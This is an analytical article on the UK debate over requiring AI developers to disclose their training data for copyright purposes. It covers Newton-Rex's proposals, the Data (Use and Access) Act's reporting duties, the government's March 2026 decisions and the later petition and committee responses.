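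Newton-Rex proposed that companies disclose enough for an outsider to rebuild the dataset. A company would have to say which ready-made collections it had used, how it had crawled the web and filtered the results, which addresses it had visited, and when. Copyright owners could then check the dataset for their own work. At present, an owner who suspects a company of using their work often has to prompt its model repeatedly in the hope of producing a recognisable copy. Newton-Rex said this is slow and does not always work.

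Rebuilding a dataset exactly is harder than Newton-Rex suggested, because web pages change and disappear, and a date is useful only if somebody kept a copy from that day. This matters little to a photographer who wants to find her own website on a list, but it is a bigger problem for the composer in his choir example, who could not find the recording in a list of addresses if he did not know it existed. Somebody would have to search the contents of the files, using the kind of recognition software that Newton-Rex considers unreliable.

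His test also conflicts with Kidron's assurance that companies could keep their methods of selecting data secret, because he would make them reveal their filtering rules. He dismissed the worry about trade secrets because, he said, AI companies mostly use the same data. He recalled that Stability once hired a consultant for a single afternoon to list the music datasets it could probably get. That is a fair reason to think the sources are no secret, but the filtering rules still could be. A company could meet most owners' needs by publishing the final list of addresses and keeping the rules to itself.

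Selhi wanted even more detail in some respects. DACS had drawn up a framework with ten types of information because it needs to know which copy of a picture a company used before it can work out the licence. The same picture may appear on a book cover, inside a magazine and in a visitor's photograph of a gallery. But she would let companies share this information under a confidentiality agreement. Newton-Rex disagreed with her only on this point. He insisted that the information "has to be public" because most individuals would otherwise never see it.

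Newton-Rex's and Selhi's positions suit the people they speak for. DACS represents 150,000 artists and can negotiate in private on their behalf, while an artist outside such an organisation has nobody to sign the agreement for them. Amendment 49D, which dropped the duty to publish, would have suited Selhi better than Newton-Rex.

The hardest objection for Newton-Rex to answer is that developers would go elsewhere. Julia Willemyns of the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, told the BBC that the measures would "offshore AI development" and would not stop foreign companies from using British work. Colville added that companies were complaining even about the European Union's rules, which require only a public summary of training data. Newton-Rex thinks those rules let companies hide too much. He quoted the AI researcher Yam Peleg, who said that most companies conceal their data because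 they fear lawsuits, and cited Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

If Peleg is right, disclosure costs little to carry out but could expose a company to enormous claims, giving it a strong reason to avoid Britain. Newton-Rex accepted this, telling Colville that if a company had "stolen half the world's work", he was "perfectly fine with putting them off coming here". His position is consistent, but hard for a government to adopt when it is trying to attract AI investment.

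Willemyns was also partly right about foreign companies. Amendment 49B would have made many of them disclose their data, but it would not have made their training abroad unlawful. Getty, for example, could not pursue its claim over training even though LAION had published its list of image addresses. Disclosure would have helped owners negotiate with companies everywhere, but it would have helped them sue only where the copying broke local law.

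### The letter of September 2025

On 15 September 2025, three months after the bill became law, Newton-Rex signed another letter to Starmer, this time as chief executive of Fairly Trained. Elton John, McCartney and Mick Jagger signed too, along with trade bodies, publishers and two AI music companies, LifeScore and Voice Swap AI. They argued that ministers had breached creators' human rights by removing the transparency amendments. They asked the government to justify its refusal to make the existing law enforceable, but did not ask for a new amendment. They said they were considering their "further options".

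The letter relied on three international agreements. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects authors' material interests in their work, and the Berne Convention sets minimum standards for copyright. The European Convention on Human Rights protects possessions. The signatories took these to include copyright, citing a case that the founders of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay brought against Sweden.

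In that case the European Court of Human Rights treated copyright as property that a state may protect, and it upheld Sweden's right to punish people who had helped others infringe it, but it did not decide that a state must force companies to reveal what they have copied. The signatories also quoted Kyle's admission on 22 May that AI models had already absorbed much content, "usually from other territories and under the current law". They took this as evidence that companies were breaking British law, but the reference to other territories suggests otherwise, since British copyright law does not cover copying abroad.

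## What the Act required and what followed

Under the compromise of June 2025, the Data (Use and Access) Act required the technology secretary to publish three documents on copyright and AI.

| Section | Document | Deadline | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | Economic impact assessment of the consultation's four options | 18 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 |
| 136 | Report on the use of copyright works to develop AI | 18 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 |
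| 137 | Progress statement | 18 December 2025 | 15 December 2025 |

Section 136, in Part 7 of the Act (*Other provision about use of, or access to, data*), lists five subjects for the report: technical tools for controlling how developers access and use works, the effect of copyright on developers' access to data, disclosure, licensing, and enforcement, "including enforcement by a regulator". On each subject the minister had to "make proposals", including proposals about AI systems developed outside the UK. The Act did not define a proposal, and many of the proposals ministers eventually published were to keep monitoring developments.

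### The progress statement

In June 2025 Peter Kyle admitted that naming a preferred option in the consultation had been a mistake. By September Liz Kendall had replaced him as technology secretary. In the UK Parliament's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update* (2025), she said that many countries were struggling with the issue and there was no clear consensus.

The *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), published by her department (DSIT) and the culture department (DCMS), gave the first figures on what respondents wanted. About 80 officials had read the responses themselves, because the government had promised not to use AI for this. Of the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online survey, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in all cases, 7% wanted no change to the law, 3% supported the opt-out and 0.5% supported a broad exception.

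In March 2026 the government revised the first two figures to 81% and 10%, because it had counted preferences stated by email. If the new percentages are shares of all 11,520 responses, only about three in ten of the emails backed compulsory licensing, and about as many asked for no change. The difference matters less than it seems to, because many supporters of compulsory licensing were content with existing copyright law and wanted help enforcing it, above all through transparency.

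These figures help settle the argument between Kidron and Chris Bryant about who had responded. The government now acknowledged that most responses reflected the views of copyright owners and the creative industries, as Kidron had said. The figures don't measure public opinion, since people chose whether to respond and just under a third of the responses used templates that campaign groups had circulated.

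Ministers had also told Parliament that disclosure needed detailed work with each industry. A working group of outside experts met to discuss it on 2 December 2025, more than five months after the bill became law. DSIT and DCMS had asked the group what a legal duty to disclose might include and how it might vary between types of company. Members broadly agreed that copyright owners should get information they could act on, but could not agree how detailed it had to be.

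### The decisions of March 2026

The UK government published the two main documents on the last day the Act allowed. They run to 125 and 52 pages, according to Berry and Huang, lawyers at Linklaters. In the longer one, the government announced that a copyright exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It said it would not reform copyright until it was confident that a change would serve both the creative industries and the wider economy.

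Creators had opposed the opt-out because they expected few people to manage to use it, which would let developers take almost everything. Several AI developers had opposed it because they expected so many owners to opt out that the exception would be useless to them. The government said it could not forecast which would happen. Both predictions could have come true, because large publishers have staff to register objections and most individuals do not. Newton-Rex's evidence on low take-up fits the creators' prediction, but it is little guide to what the owners of the most valuable catalogues would have done.

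Ministers rejected the broad exception more firmly, saying they would not take it forward "at this time". They never said this about the opt-out, so Newton-Rex's complaint that the opt-out was still an option is a fair reading of the text. However, ministers gave so many reasons to doubt the opt-out that they would find it hard to revive.

They also raised a new possibility, a narrower exception for scientific research or for public purposes such as finding harmful material online. It might let a laboratory train a model on published papers to look for new medicines without letting a company copy songs to build a music generator. The government had not defined the exception's limits and wanted more evidence first.

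The most definite change to copyright law that ministers proposed was to end the protection Britain has given since 1988 to works that a computer generates without a human author. This change did not concern the training of AI models.

Ministers decided to leave the law on models trained abroad unchanged for now and wait for the courts. The High Court had already ruled on part of the question in Getty's case against Stability AI. It held that a model trained in another country could in principle be an "infringing copy" when someone brings it into Britain, but only if it contains copies of protected works. Getty had not shown that Stable Diffusion contained any.

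Getty has appealed, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal cannot settle whether training in Britain requires a licence, because Getty had already dropped that claim. A list of training data would also not be enough to win a case like this one, since a developer can train a model on a photograph without the finished model storing it.

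### The evidence on costs and benefits

The impact assessment put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option and did not identify a preferred one. A member of the Lords asked whether it met the government's obligations under section 135. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied in April that the section required an assessment of each of the four options, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is probably legally correct, but Parliament learned little from the assessment about how large the effects might be.

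The UK government used OECD estimates to suggest that AI adoption could add £55 billion to £140 billion to the British economy in 2030. That range covers AI as a whole, and nobody had estimated how much of it depended on copyright law. The creative industries contributed £146 billion in 2024 and the AI sector about £12 billion, but the two figures can't be reliably compared because £62 billion of the creative total came from software and computer services, which include many AI companies.

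The assessment was more useful on where AI training takes place. The government knew of no leading general-purpose model being trained in a British data centre, so it had little such training to protect. A broad exception might attract some, though energy prices and access to computing power would also affect where companies trained their models.

Ministers had accepted in 2024 that secrecy about training data makes copyright hard to enforce. They now added that it also makes licences harder for owners to value. In one survey of artists, 22% said that AI developers had used their work and 63% were unsure. In another, by a musicians' organisation, 99% said that companies had scraped their work without consent. The surveys asked different groups, but most of the artists did not know whether their work had been used, so it is doubtful that nearly every musician had proof.

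### Best practice instead of a duty

More than 90% of those who answered the consultation's question on disclosure thought AI developers should reveal the sources of their training material. Technology companies also said they favoured transparency, but wanted it to be voluntary and general. They argued that a list of individual works would be expensive to compile because one file may contain several works with different owners, many files have no reliable ownership information, and developers discard some of what they collect. But Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models for other developers, said documentation was no great burden with the right tools, and that the best-documented datasets on its site were also the most downloaded.

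Some respondents suggested disclosure at two levels. A company would publish a list of its datasets, and a copyright owner who suspected it of using their work could ask for details, much as people can ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. This would answer many of the developers' objections to full public disclosure. It would also address Newton-Rex's main concern about private disclosure by helping artists who have no organisation to negotiate for them. But an artist would have to ask each company separately, and would need some reason to suspect that it had used her work.

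The UK government did not adopt this plan or any other. It agreed that greater transparency would help owners assert their rights, and proposed to develop "best practice" with industry and other experts while monitoring the effects of foreign rules. This work would "inform any future potential legislation". The Act had required ministers to consider a regulator, and they said they would examine the case for one if they introduced legislation.

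The foreign rules require much less than Kidron's amendments would have. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, naming the main public datasets and describing the web crawlers they used. They do not have to list individual works or reveal trade secrets. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" that covers where datasets came from, whether they include copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

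A novelist could read both summaries and still not know whether a company had trained on her book. If the European summary named a public dataset, she could search it, as authors have done with The Pile. The summary would help her less if the company had collected the material with its own crawler.

Both sets of rules apply to companies that want to sell in those markets, wherever they train their models. The government acknowledged that a British rule could work the same way, as amendment 49B would have.

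### The case for a mandatory rule

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had questioned Newton-Rex in December, made its own recommendations in the report *AI, copyright and the creative industries*. The government's response, published in May 2026, confirmed its March position. In *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), the committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, welcomed the retreat from the opt-out but said that "best practice alone" would not promote licensing or make companies comply. She wanted a legal duty of transparency for large AI developers.

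The government's own analysis supports Keeley's argument. Ministers had noted in March that a company may fear losing ground if it discloses its data and its competitors do not. Agreed standards would show a willing company what to publish, but would not remove that fear or the fear of being sued. A legal duty would at least apply to its competitors too. By limiting the duty to large developers, Keeley also avoided the objection that start-ups could not afford it. Large foreign companies might still withhold their models from Britain, though that risk would be small if Britain required only what they already publish in Europe. The risk would grow the more Britain required them to tell individual copyright owners.

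Keeley also asked ministers to rule out any reform that would weaken the incentive to buy licences, including an exception for commercial research. The Society of Authors had told the consultation that the government's proposals were themselves "creating uncertainty" and harming the licensing market, which matches what Reema Selhi of DACS had heard from image-generator companies. The government removed one reason for companies to delay buying licences when it dropped its preference for the opt-out, but they could still wait to see whether it would adopt one of the other exceptions it kept under consideration. As a quicker step, Keeley suggested that the government make transparency and respect for copyright conditions of funding from its recently launched Sovereign AI Fund, which was set up to support promising AI companies.

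### A new government and an unfinished review

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and appointed Kanishka Narayan to the new post of minister for AI, attending cabinet. The announcement did not mention intellectual property (World IP Review, *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*). On 17 August, Keeley (2026) appealed directly to the new prime minister in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*.

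Ten days later the government had to state its position on disclosure again, because Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, had passed the 10,000 signatures that require a government response. The petition asked for a law that would make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they used, in enough detail for creators to recognise their own. It was still far short of the 100,000 signatures needed for Parliament to consider a debate.

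The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade answered on 27 August, neither accepting nor rejecting a legal duty. Officials were reviewing how creators can control their work online. The review would cover best practice on transparency and inform a decision on whether to legislate. Officials were still asking what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. Amendment 49D would have given ministers up to 18 months to answer the same questions and then required them to produce regulations, but the review had no such deadline.

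On 13 October Caroline Dinenage wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries, on behalf of her Commons committee. Departments had changed after Burnham took office, and she said it was still unclear which minister and department were responsible for AI and copyright. The petition reply suggests that the business department was at least handling the question of disclosure. The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) places Narayan in both the business department and the Cabinet Office, while Murray works in the culture department.

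Dinenage also asked when the government would publish its review of creators' control and transparency. Other work promised in March seemed to be running late. Ministers had planned to open a consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance) in the summer. She asked when it would begin, and whether an interim report on labelling AI-generated material would still appear in the autumn. She wanted answers by 30 October, but the government does not appear to have published any by early December 2026.
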